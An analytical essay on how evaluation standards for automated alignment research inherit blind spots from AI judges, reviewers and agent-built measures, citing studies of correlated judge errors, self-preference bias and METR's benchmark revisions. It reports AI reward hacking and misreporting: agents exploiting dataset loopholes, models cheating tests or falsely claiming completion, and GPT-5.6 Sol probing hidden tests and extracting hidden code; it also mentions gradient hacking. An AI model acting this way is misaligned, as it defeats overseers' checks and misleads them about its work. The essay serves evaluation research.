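Reviewers who develop a standard using the work of weaker AI researchers can correct only the mistakes that somebody notices. A blind spot that the researchers and the reviewers share therefore tends to survive every revision of the standard.

A standard can miss errors that the weaker system it was built on never made. It can also inherit blind spots from AI judges, human reviewers, or measures that the agents propose themselves.

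### Errors that the weaker system never made

Suppose a system makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 reports, and reviewers read 300 reports while they write their criteria. The chance that they never see the mistake is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. The laboratory then replaces the system with a more capable one that makes the mistake in one of every 20 reports. About 15 of its first 300 reports will contain the mistake, and if the reviewers never saw it, no criterion will reject those reports. Reading 3,000 of the old reports would have cut the chance of missing the mistake to 5%. But if the old system could not make the mistake, reading more of its reports would not have helped.

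Some shortcuts take skill. On the coding data in the weak-to-strong study by Wen and colleagues, some agents wrote test programs, ran the code and read off the answers. An agent that could not write working tests would not have revealed this loophole. The researchers had collected the code samples from several language models so that no single model's style would influence the result. But the agents learned to group the samples by the model that wrote them and worked out which groups contained more correct code.

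Chen and colleagues foresee the same gap in benchmarks. Some failures are too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure, yet could become dangerous in later ones. Without a benchmark, an automated researcher has nothing to optimise. Bowkis and colleagues mention gradient hacking, in which a model acts during training to influence how training changes it. Reviewers have no example to learn from if their systems cannot do this.

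In online discussion of the Bowkis paper, one reader compared the problem to the way banks priced bundles of mortgages before 2008. Analysts estimated how often loans would fail together using data from years when house prices had only risen. Their models suited that period but went badly wrong when prices stopped rising. The reader doubted that held-out test data would have exposed the mistake, and data from the same years would have confirmed the models.

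### AI judges that repeat the author's mistakes

In the study of ten alignment failures, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and checked the code. How much a second checker adds depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. If each of two checkers misses a share *m* of all errors, the share that both miss is

both miss = *m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both checkers always miss the same errors. If each misses 10% and they are independent, both miss 0.1² = 0.01, or 1%. If their misses correlate at 0.6, both miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.064, or 6.4%. Out of 1,000 errors, 64 get through instead of 10. The second checker now misses 64% of the errors that the first one let through.

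A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for today's best models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges choose the better answer in pairs that already had a trusted label. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs from one dataset. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, close to the 7.4 times or so that the formula gives for an error rate of 8%. On 300 pairs from another dataset, where the three judges averaged only 71% accuracy, the correlation was 0.60.

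Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. Across the six frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors correlated at 0.42 between companies and at 0.40 among three Gemini models. Adjusting for how hard each question was for smaller models barely changed the result on the first dataset. The researchers could not identify what caused the correlation. One possible cause was training on human preferences, but when they fine-tuned three small models this way, the models' errors became slightly less correlated.

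A standard formula converts the correlation into a number of independent votes. For *n* judges it is

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

The three frontier judges count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine models counted as 2.2 votes. Adding equally correlated judges could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time.

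Different models also often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even across different companies and designs.

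*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, in a legal test of 15 models, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Kim and colleagues also show how this distorts grades, using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself. It also rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong, so it underrated stronger models. A laboratory that kept an old judge for a new automated researcher might therefore reject some of the new system's best work and accept errors that the two share.

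Models that look different may still fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers to open-ended questions did not, alone, predict which pairs would share wrong answers. A measure based on file compression was a better predictor. Two models' texts share patterns if they compress into much less space together than separately. After correction for the mix of characters in the texts, the most different pairs had about half as much shared failure beyond chance as the most similar pairs.

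All these studies used tasks with known or agreed answers, so none of them measured overlap on alignment research. The overlap could be smaller there, since researchers have many ways to be wrong, or larger, since models are trained on much of the same small literature.

### Judges that prefer their own kind of work

A model that grades its own output might miss a mistake because the misunderstanding that caused it also affects the grading. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas" or passing a particular software test. Among outputs that failed a requirement, they divided the rate at which each judge passed its own outputs by the rate at which it passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no bias.

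Precise criteria evidently do not make an AI judge neutral. On programming problems, most judges had ratios clearly above 1, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.8 and GPT-5 at 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on that test, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio probably compares two small rates. On simple instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of the results were statistically significant. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

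Newer models showed a similar pattern on medical questions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote each one. Each model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models did, by 1.22 places on average. Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced this bias slightly. In longer conversations with simulated patients, the bias was about half as large.

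All the judges ranked the same texts, so a model gained nothing in this comparison by writing better answers, as it could in earlier research. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that beats a weaker rival every time is right to choose itself every time. But Ansari and colleagues had no correct ranking to compare against, so they cannot show that the models that wrote the texts ranked them less accurately than the others did. Their result does show that a model and its judge share tastes, which makes the judge's approval weaker evidence.

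The evidence on whether AI reviewers favour AI-written scientific papers is mixed. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that AI reviewers gave higher scores to AI-written papers, whichever model did the reviewing. People who compared 15 pairs with especially large score gaps preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI paper in 33.3%, but so few pairs, chosen because they were extreme, are weak evidence. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) describes a test on 60 papers written with AI help and 480 written without it, all submitted to a machine learning conference. Fully AI-generated reviews were more lenient towards all papers, not especially the AI-assisted ones. The gap was widest for poor papers, some of which human reviewers would have rejected. A judge like that would let bad research through even if it didn't favour AI-written work.

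### What human reviewers learn to approve

Training on human approval can teach a system to avoid the errors that people catch while still making the errors they miss. Suppose an automated researcher's reports contain 100 obvious errors, such as a wrong average, and 100 subtle ones, such as an experiment that is irrelevant to the claim. If reviewers catch 90 of the obvious errors and 20 of the subtle ones, 90 errors remain in the accepted work, and 80 of them are subtle.

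The developer now trains the next system on the reviewers' verdicts. Suppose the training removes nine-tenths of the kinds of errors that reviewers caught and has no effect on the rest. The new system makes 100 − 81 = 19 obvious errors and 100 − 18 = 82 subtle ones. Reviewers with the same skill catch about 34 errors, down from 110, and miss about 67, down from 90. They catch 70% fewer errors, but the accepted work contains only 25% fewer.

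A standard built on this record would have the same weakness. In the first round, reviewers could write criteria from 110 errors, 90 of which were obvious. These figures may also understate the weakness, because they assume that reviewers stay equally strict, but the reviewers' criteria may drift towards what the system produces.

### Measures that agents propose

Bowkis and colleagues expect measures of alignment designed by AI agents to contain more hard-to-spot flaws than measures designed by people. Suppose 20 studies each use a measure with a 10% chance of a serious flaw. If each measure is designed separately, two studies are wrong on average, and the chance that more than half are wrong is less than one in a million. If all 20 use the same measure, the average is still two, but there is a 10% chance that they are all wrong. A laboratory that combined their results would see 20 studies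 in agreement whether or not the shared measure was flawed.

Testing on new data may not reveal the flaw. In Wen and colleagues' mathematics dataset, the most common answer to each problem was often the right one, and the agents used this instead of learning to judge the solutions. Some such tricks also worked on test questions from different sources, which the team had included to catch methods that fitted the original data too closely. To catch these tricks, whoever chose the questions would have had to suspect the pattern first.

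### How undetected errors could reach a deployed system

Bowkis and colleagues combine these concerns into an argument that automated alignment research could fail even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. They assume that the first agent in the sequence has no hidden objective. They also set aside cases where researchers know they have failed to solve a problem, and focus on safety assessments that are convincing but wrong.

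The argument's first premise is that the research must end in an overall safety assessment that is well calibrated and shows low risk. The second is that producing such an assessment requires some hard-to-supervise tasks, which people judge unreliably. These include combining many results whose uncertainties are linked, choosing which research directions deserve resources, and deciding how much a proxy, such as a test of honesty, reveals about how a model would really behave.

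They infer from this that the research will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, whether people or AI systems trained on people's judgements do the work. They cite the false results that current models already produce on hard tasks. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Because these errors were detected, they show only that models make such errors, not that the errors go unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

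The next premise is that errors in AI research will be harder to spot than errors in human research, and they give five reasons:

- Training for human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Human researchers also want approval, but nobody optimises them for it as strongly.
- AI systems make mistakes that people would not make and so do not look for. An agent might save a test for hidden objectives in a file called `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
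- Agents with the same weights, training process and data produce research whose errors are more closely linked.
- Agents can produce far more research, which makes links between results harder to find and puts reviewers under pressure to work fast.
- The solution for a superhuman system may depend on concepts that people cannot follow, in which case they cannot identify an error at all.

Measurements of error overlap support the point about shared training. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons and examples for the other points, but nobody has yet compared how often reviewers miss errors in human and AI alignment research of equal difficulty.

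The last premise is that alignment lacks the safe feedback that would correct such errors. They conclude that agents must do the hard-to-supervise tasks reliably the first time, and that training on human approval cannot ensure this. One alternative is to train agents on similar tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over, but it is hard to verify that it does without checking the harder task. The other is to break a hard question into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate it. Some of the smaller questions will still need judgement, and current methods offer no good way to recombine answers whose errors are linked.

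### Ten papers that rest on one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the problem of linked evidence with ten papers that each support the claim that a new system has no hidden objective, and that all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave. They don't quantify the effect, but it is easy to calculate.

Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a study always gives a favourable result if the system is safe but does so only half the time if it is unsafe. A favourable study then multiplies the odds of safety by 1 / 0.5 = 2. Ten independent favourable studies multiply them by 2¹⁰, which gives odds of 1,024 to 1, or about a 0.1% chance that the system is unsafe.

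Now suppose that all ten methods depend on one assumption, which is 80% likely to be true. If it is false, every paper comes out favourable whether the system is safe or not. The chance of ten favourable papers is then:

- for a safe system, 1
- for an unsafe system, 0.8 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.2 × 1 = 0.0008 + 0.2 = 0.2008

The odds of safety are 1 / 0.2008, or about 5 to 1, and the chance that the system is unsafe is about one in six. Almost all of that risk comes from the 20% chance that the assumption is false, which further papers of the same kind cannot reduce:

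| Favourable papers | Odds if independent | Odds if all share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 4.98 to 1 |
| Any larger number | No limit | Never above 5 to 1 |

If researchers tested the assumption and became 99% sure of it, the same ten papers would give odds of about 91 to 1. If instead five papers depended on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption was independently 80% likely to be true, the odds would be 4.4 × 4.4, or about 20 to 1.

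The assessors may not know which assumptions the papers share. Checking the papers in pairs may not be enough, because, as Bowkis and colleagues note, groups of papers can be linked even when no pair is. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that three papers are all wrong, and a one-in-four chance for each that it alone is wrong. Each paper is wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, just as if they were independent. But all three are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as if they were independent.

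The links between papers can also change. If several papers rely on the assumption that gradient hacking is too advanced for the system under study, they all fail once a system learns to do it.

### Many papers, few ideas

The number of separate ideas behind a body of research matters more than the number of papers. Both of Anthropic's studies of automated researchers found that agents tend to converge on a few ideas. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training, combining several models, and filtering the training data. They then measured variety by Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of ideas in each family. Entropy is 0 when all ideas belong to one family and 3.46 bits when they are spread evenly across all eleven.

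Without assigned starting points, the nine agents soon converged on a few families of methods, mainly self-training. Wen and colleagues call this entropy collapse. Assigning starting points prevented it. Having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance did not help, because the pool was also heavily skewed towards a few directions. Extra sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but did not eliminate it.

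Chen and colleagues found even stronger convergence when they pooled the 1,601 methods in their study. Of the methods for stopping models from flattering users, 98% trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. If ideas split 98% to 2% between two families, the entropy is only 0.14 bits.

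Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature. At the start of each run, four agents wrote a survey of earlier work, and all five researchers read it. If training a model on its own unflattering answers has a side effect that the benchmarks miss, nearly every method for that failure will probably share it. Reviewers who developed criteria on these papers would learn a lot about one approach's weaknesses and almost nothing about those of other approaches.

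The agents may have converged because the approach works. For jailbreaks and overconfident answers, they switched to a different training method once it scored better, and greater variety was not associated with higher scores. Chen and colleagues also ran two agents that could use only methods an AI judge considered novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for flattery and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for human ideas. Benchmark scores were as good as before or better. In the separate audit, however, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on flattery.

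On that scale, even the agents' ordinary winning methods were slightly more novel than the human ideas. The comparison depends on how an AI judge rates novelty. It also rates each idea separately, so it does not show whether a hundred human proposals would have varied more than a hundred from the agents.

### Objections to the argument

Some readers accept that AI research will contain hidden errors but doubt that people will be fooled by it. One argued, in discussion of the Bowkis paper, that people usually trust work less when they have delegated it. They will know that some AI research is bad but not which parts, so they will give all of it less weight. A million AI papers might then change their minds only as much as a few thousand human ones. On this view, lost productivity is the main problem and overconfidence is a smaller one.

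This is a plausible account of careful readers, but the size of the discount is hard to get right. In the example of the ten papers, a reader who lets each one multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 2 still ends up at 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, when the correct figure is 5 to 1. To reach that figure, each paper would have to multiply the odds by only 1.17, or by 1.02 if there were a hundred papers. The right discount depends on how many papers share the assumption, so readers have to discount the group as a whole rather than each paper separately.

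Another reader, who works on testing physical AI systems, thought the paper overstated how much of the problem cannot be supervised. Engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many their tests cover, and keep looking for kinds they missed. Once someone discovers a failure, testing for it usually becomes routine. The reader conceded that this does not solve the problem of linked evidence or show that a proxy is relevant, and that the search for missing situations never ends. But it would leave fewer tasks that depend on unreliable judgement, perhaps mainly those where a system behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

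A third reader thought the argument applied only to a narrow plan in which each AI system tests the next one, and hoped that AI researchers would instead build a theory of alignment from the ground up. People would then have to judge whether that theory was right, which would not necessarily be easier, because they might well be unable to follow it.

### People who write standards in advance share blind spots too

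Fixed standards also contain shared errors, which makes the four routes a much weaker objection to co-developed standards than they would otherwise be. Three experts checked every task in SWE-bench Verified, and the audit still found serious flaws in many of the tasks it examined. Bowkis and colleagues list biases shared by human reviewers as one source of linked error, and their argument that judgement is unreliable also applies to people who write a standard years in advance.

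In a rough comparison using Kohli's data, the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes on three datasets, and human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8. People shared errors too, but fewer. The comparison probably favors people, because the correct answer was whatever most of them had chosen. If most annotators made the same mistake, it counted as the correct answer, and a model that avoided it was marked wrong.

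Mistakes by weaker systems are also easier to see. Bowkis and colleagues note that current models often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. Carlsmith's view that people have a good record of evaluating normal science also supports this. The advantage lasts only while later failures resemble the earlier ones.

Hossain and colleagues offer some evidence on that question. They found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and those of much smaller open-weight models. For two judges with different error rates *a* and *b*, the share of cases in which both are wrong is

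*a* × *b* + *ρ* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

Typical error rates in the study are 8% for a frontier judge and 34% for a small model. If their errors have a correlation of 0.07, both are wrong in 3.6% of cases. The small model is therefore right in about 55% of the cases the frontier judge gets wrong, while a second frontier judge, whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 with the first's, is right in only about 40% of them. But the small model also contradicts about a third of the frontier judge's correct verdicts, and somebody has to sort out those false alarms.

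An old, weak judge may therefore still be useful for checking a new system's work. But the same low correlation suggests that a weak system's mistakes are a poor guide to a strong system's, so criteria reviewers wrote from the old system's work may miss most of the new one's errors.

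## Arrangements that fix some parts of a standard and revise others

A laboratory can fix some of a standard's six parts and keep revising the others. For example, it might fix the test data, so that people can't choose data to suit the work they are judging, and keep correcting the measure, because its mistakes often show up only in use. Such arrangements reduce the risk that the standard goes out of date, the risk that it inherits a blind spot, or both slightly. Nearly all of them take up experts' time.

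### Keeping the question and the hidden data, changing the measure

In the simplest arrangement, people fix the question and the hidden test data and store every raw result, but can later change how they score those results. Nobody can then pick new test cases that favor the current systems, and people can still replace a badly designed score.

METR's time horizon shows why the freedom to change the measure is worth having. METR models the chance that an AI system completes a task as

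P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the system's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In its March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) edited the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. A better record ought to give a longer horizon, but the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and a steep curve treats such a failure as almost impossible. The fit flattens the curve to make room for those failures, and a flatter curve crosses 50% later.

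Anyone can recognise this as a fault without knowing which company's model a fix would help. METR had stored the results, so it could also look for a fix without running any model again. It fitted several other curves to the same data. To compare them, it left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked the curve's predictions for the missing family. The curve that has the same steepness for every model predicted best.

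This freedom could let an evaluator who wanted a high or a low figure get one without changing the data, since the reasonable curves gave 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. A laboratory can limit this by deciding how it will choose between measures before it sees how each one affects the scores. It could use METR's test of how well each measure predicts left-out tasks, because the result doesn't depend on whose score rises.

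Frozen data can still leak or become too easy. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left them out, most models' 50% horizons moved by no more than 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects the noise in such a small set of tasks. Changing the curve cannot settle whether leakage or noise explains the drop. METR would need new long tasks that nobody outside has seen, which would mean revising the part of the standard that this arrangement was supposed to keep fixed.

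### Writing the rule for changes in advance

Medical researchers have worked for decades on how to change an experiment while it is running. In an adaptive clinical trial, researchers may drop a dose or enlarge the trial partway through. In its 2019 guidance on adaptive designs, the US Food and Drug Administration accepts such changes if the sponsor planned them before the trial, including when it would look at the data and what would trigger each change. E20, a draft guideline that the International Council for Harmonisation released for comment in June 2025, has the same condition.

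Regulators insist on this because each look at the data is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a reworded criterion matches expert judgement better than the old wording, and the two are in fact equally good. As expert verdicts accumulate, the measured difference moves above and below zero by luck. If the laboratory tests once, after collecting all the data, at the usual 5% significance level, it will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. If it tests at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant difference, it will be wrong about 14% of the time, and with ten tests about 19%.

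Trial statisticians treat the 5% as a budget and spend it across the looks. Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 that every look should use the same, stricter threshold. Two years later Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed thresholds that are extremely strict early on and approach the usual one at the end. This is how the two schemes work for the comparison of old and new wording, which needs about 160 expert judgements per version to detect a large improvement:

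| Look | Judgements per version so far | Pocock threshold | O'Brien–Fleming threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 64 | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 96 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 128 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 160 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

The thresholds in each column keep the total chance of a false finding at 5%. They add up to more than 5% because the looks share data, so a lucky run at the third look usually persists at the fourth. To keep the same chance of detecting a real improvement, a laboratory would need about 23% more data under Pocock's scheme and about 3% more under O'Brien and Fleming's. O'Brien and Fleming's scheme suits revisions of a standard better, since there is seldom any hurry to adopt a new wording after only 32 judgements.

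These thresholds apply to one wording of the criterion. If the laboratory rewrites it between looks, the earlier judgements have already influenced the new text and cannot test it fairly, so the laboratory has to start again with fresh ones. Each new wording also draws on the same budget. If the laboratory tests five rewordings at 5% each and none is better than the original, it has a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% chance of adopting at least one by mistake. Testing each at 1% reduces this to 4.9%, but each test then needs about 240 judgements instead of 160. At six minutes per item and two items per judgement, that raises the expert time for each version from 32 hours to 48.

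Not every change has to draw on the budget. The FDA considers that changes have little or no effect on false positives when the people making them have seen only pooled results, which do not show which treatment is doing better. A laboratory can likewise clarify an ambiguous criterion before anyone calculates how the change affects the ranking of methods. It might also let reviewers tighten criteria at any time but loosen them only at scheduled looks, because tightening a criterion cannot let in bad work that the old wording would have stopped. Tightening can still distort a ranking if it disqualifies one method's closest rival.

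A rule written in advance reduces criteria drift, because reviewers who have got used to a system's output cannot relax the standard on the spot. It helps less with events that nobody planned for. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up. In some tasks the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

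The way evaluators count cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model attempts a task six times, succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly once, and passes by cheating three times. Its success rate is 83% if cheating counts as success, 33% if it counts as failure, and 67% if the evaluators discard the cheating runs. There are reasons for each choice, so evaluators should make it before they know which model it will help. Clinical trial statisticians face the same problem when patients stop taking the drug, and international guidelines ask them to state beforehand how they will count such patients.

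METR says it tunes an agent's tools on a small set of development tasks before running the larger test suite. At that stage, a laboratory could also settle how it will treat cheating. It would have to freeze the wording of the instructions too, since METR believes that prompts affect how often a model cheats.

### Scoring the same systems under the old and new versions

Changing the test data, like rewording a criterion, makes old and new scores incomparable unless the laboratory runs at least some of the same systems through both versions. METR faced this problem on 29 January 2026, when it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, usually because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors (METR, 2026). At the same time it moved its evaluations from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed.

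METR re-scored 14 of the 33 models for which it had earlier estimates. Several of the others were no longer publicly available, some of the oldest would have needed extensive changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and some were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, from 289 minutes to 320.

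Comparing scores from different versions can therefore mislead. The new score for Opus 4.5 and the old one for GPT-5 would suggest that Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.3 times as long, but the ratio is 2.1 when both scores come from the old version and 1.5 when both come from the new one. The new version also shortened the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023, from 165 days to 131. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but that calculation still used the old scores for its earliest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

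METR also tried to separate the effect of the new tasks from the effect of the new software by running a few models on each combination. These are the horizons for OpenAI's o3, in minutes:

| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

On the old tasks, o3 did worse with the new software, and on the new tasks the software made almost no difference. The new tasks raised its score with both the old and the new software. METR needed the crossed runs to conclude that the tasks mattered more than the software, and that conclusion is only rough because each figure in the table could plausibly be off by a factor of two.

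METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it updated the pool without rigid selection criteria. A rule fixed in advance could address this by setting the mixture of lengths and subjects that a suite should have and requiring any replacement task to fit it. METR's choice to enlarge the suite without such a rule still seems reasonable, since the enlarged suite cut the upper limit of the estimate for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central value to 2.3 times. Even so, METR (2026) already described the suite as "nearly saturated" in its February progress report.

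The correction of 3 March took less work because it changed only the calculation. Until then, METR's fitting procedure had penalised steep curves, which made all of them slightly too shallow. If a strong model succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks and *β* is 1, the formula puts its 50% horizon at 2 × 4 = 8 hours. If the penalty pushes *β* down to 0.8, the same result gives 2 × 4^(1/0.8) = 11.3 hours. For a weak model, the penalty lowers the estimate. A model that succeeds at 20% of half-hour tasks has a horizon of 7.5 minutes when *β* is 1 and 5.3 minutes when it is 0.8. The penalty therefore exaggerated recent models' horizons, by up to 20% according to METR, tended to lower the weakest models' horizons, and made progress between them look faster than it was.

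Anyone who relied on the published horizon for Opus 4.6 in the eleven days before the correction would have had to revisit their decision. A laboratory that revises its standard likewise needs to regrade earlier results. If a revision only tightens a criterion, no rejected result can now pass, so reviewers need to regrade only the accepted ones. If it only loosens a criterion, they need to regrade only the rejected ones. They should start with results that the overall safety assessment relies on. If one of these no longer passes, they also have to recheck whatever was built on it, which requires a record of which results depend on it.

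Regrading also requires keeping the material. METR could repeat a calculation on stored runs, but it could not rerun a model its developer had withdrawn. Research results are easier to keep than access to a retired model. In the August study, Chen and colleagues had the system post a snapshot of the code with every method's score, so a later team could retrain the model and apply a new test to it.

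Versioning mainly protects against a standard going out of date without anyone knowing how much has changed. It does not show which version is right. GPT-5 has a horizon of 138 minutes on one suite and 214 on the other, and the comparison gives no reason to prefer either figure. Choosing between versions is harder when the new one measures a different kind of work, as the judgement tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November do.

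### Different models for different jobs

Separate AI systems from different companies can write the criteria, do the research and judge it. An agent then cannot write criteria to suit its own work, and a judge is less likely to favour its own style of work. Separation matters more as agents take on more of the process. Bowkis and colleagues expect that once agents write their own metrics, they will also choose research directions and increasingly assemble the safety assessments, while people act much like a funding body that evaluates the results of its grants. People are then the only independent check if copies of one system fill all the other roles.

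Using a judge from a different company than the author adds less independence than one might hope. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier judges correlated about as strongly between companies as within one. Separation still has some advantages that error correlations don't measure, since a judge from another company has no access to the author's private notes and its developer gains nothing from the author's success.

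Correlated errors also weaken the common practice of having people review only the cases where two judges disagree. Suppose each judge is wrong on 8% of reports and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the values measured for three frontier models. Out of 1,000 reports, the judges disagree on about 65, and people can correct all of those. On another 48, both judges are wrong in the same way, and nobody reviews them. The reviewers would do better to spend part of their time on a random sample of the reports that both judges accepted. If they check 60 and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the accepted reports are wrong, provided they can recognise the mistakes themselves.

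Separating the judge from the AI researcher has practical drawbacks. If one company's model is clearly the best at alignment research, any other judge will be weaker and may reject good work that it cannot follow. A laboratory would also have to send unpublished research, possibly about its own unreleased systems, to a competitor's model. A small open model avoids that but gives many more false alarms.

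People and organisations can lose independence too. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs that may involve cheating, but several people check the flagged runs and decide how to score them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without its usual safeguards, which outside evaluators need for this work. In return, METR states at the top of its account, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR still published an unflattering finding, but readers cannot tell what it would have written without that condition.

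### Testing on recent research and on planted mistakes

A revised standard may look good because the answers were in the judge's training data. A language model trained on a paper, the replies to it and the failed attempts to repeat it can reject the paper from memory, whatever the criteria are. A laboratory can test the criteria on research finished after the judge's training data ends. The judge gives its verdict without web access, and the laboratory records the verdict and waits until other researchers have repeated the experiment or shown why it fails.

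This test is clean but slow, and few alignment results get the careful independent replication it needs. If a laboratory found 30 and the judge was right about 24 of them, the judge's true accuracy could be anywhere from roughly 65% to 95%. The next model's newer training data may include the outcomes, so the laboratory has to collect a new set. Drafts and talks can also reach the training data before the paper appears.

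A faster alternative uses tasks where experts can establish the right answer and the judge cannot do so alone. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, proposed a general form of this in 2021, now called sandwiching because the system's ability lies between the ordinary user's and the expert's. The user and the system try to reach the right answer together, and the experts, who took no part, check whether they did. METR's November update contains one measurement of this sort. Newsroom America reports that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A laboratory planning to use a model to grade conceptual alignment work would learn from such a result that a better rubric may not be enough.

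Experts can also create test cases by adding a known mistake to a sound report, such as training examples that overlap with the test set. The laboratory then counts how many of the altered reports the revised standard rejects. It should also run the unaltered reports, because a judge that rejects everything would catch every planted mistake. With 40 altered reports, a catch rate of 75% has an uncertainty of about 13 percentage points either way. The estimate is precise enough to identify a bad standard but not to compare two decent ones.

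These tests address blind spots more directly than any other available method, because the right answer comes from outside the process that produced the criteria. They fail when the experts share the blind spot, since people plant the mistakes they can think of. Passing them is also weak evidence about harder work that nobody can check.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose a laboratory wants automated researchers to find a training method that makes a model less likely to say something it knows is false when a user pressures it. Each test scenario gives the model a document containing the facts. The model first answers a question about them without pressure, so graders can tell what it knew.

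1. Before the agents start, people write down the question and the pass mark. They prepare an open set of scenarios, which the agents may be scored on as often as they like, and a sealed set of 200 for a single use at the end. They also freeze the agents' instructions and decide that a method gets no score if its agent cheated to produce it.
2. Five agents work for 48 hours. A judge from a different company reads the transcripts and applies a rubric that people wrote.
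3. Reviewers may loosen or reword the rubric at two scheduled points and must record the reason before anyone recalculates the leaderboard. They test each change at the 2.5% level, on about 190 new expert judgements per version. They may tighten the rubric at any time.
4. At both points, people also read 60 randomly chosen transcripts that the judge considered honest. Outside researchers supply a few models that they have trained to lie in ways the rubric's writers do not know about. If the judge passes one of these, the reviewers have to repair the rubric before work continues.
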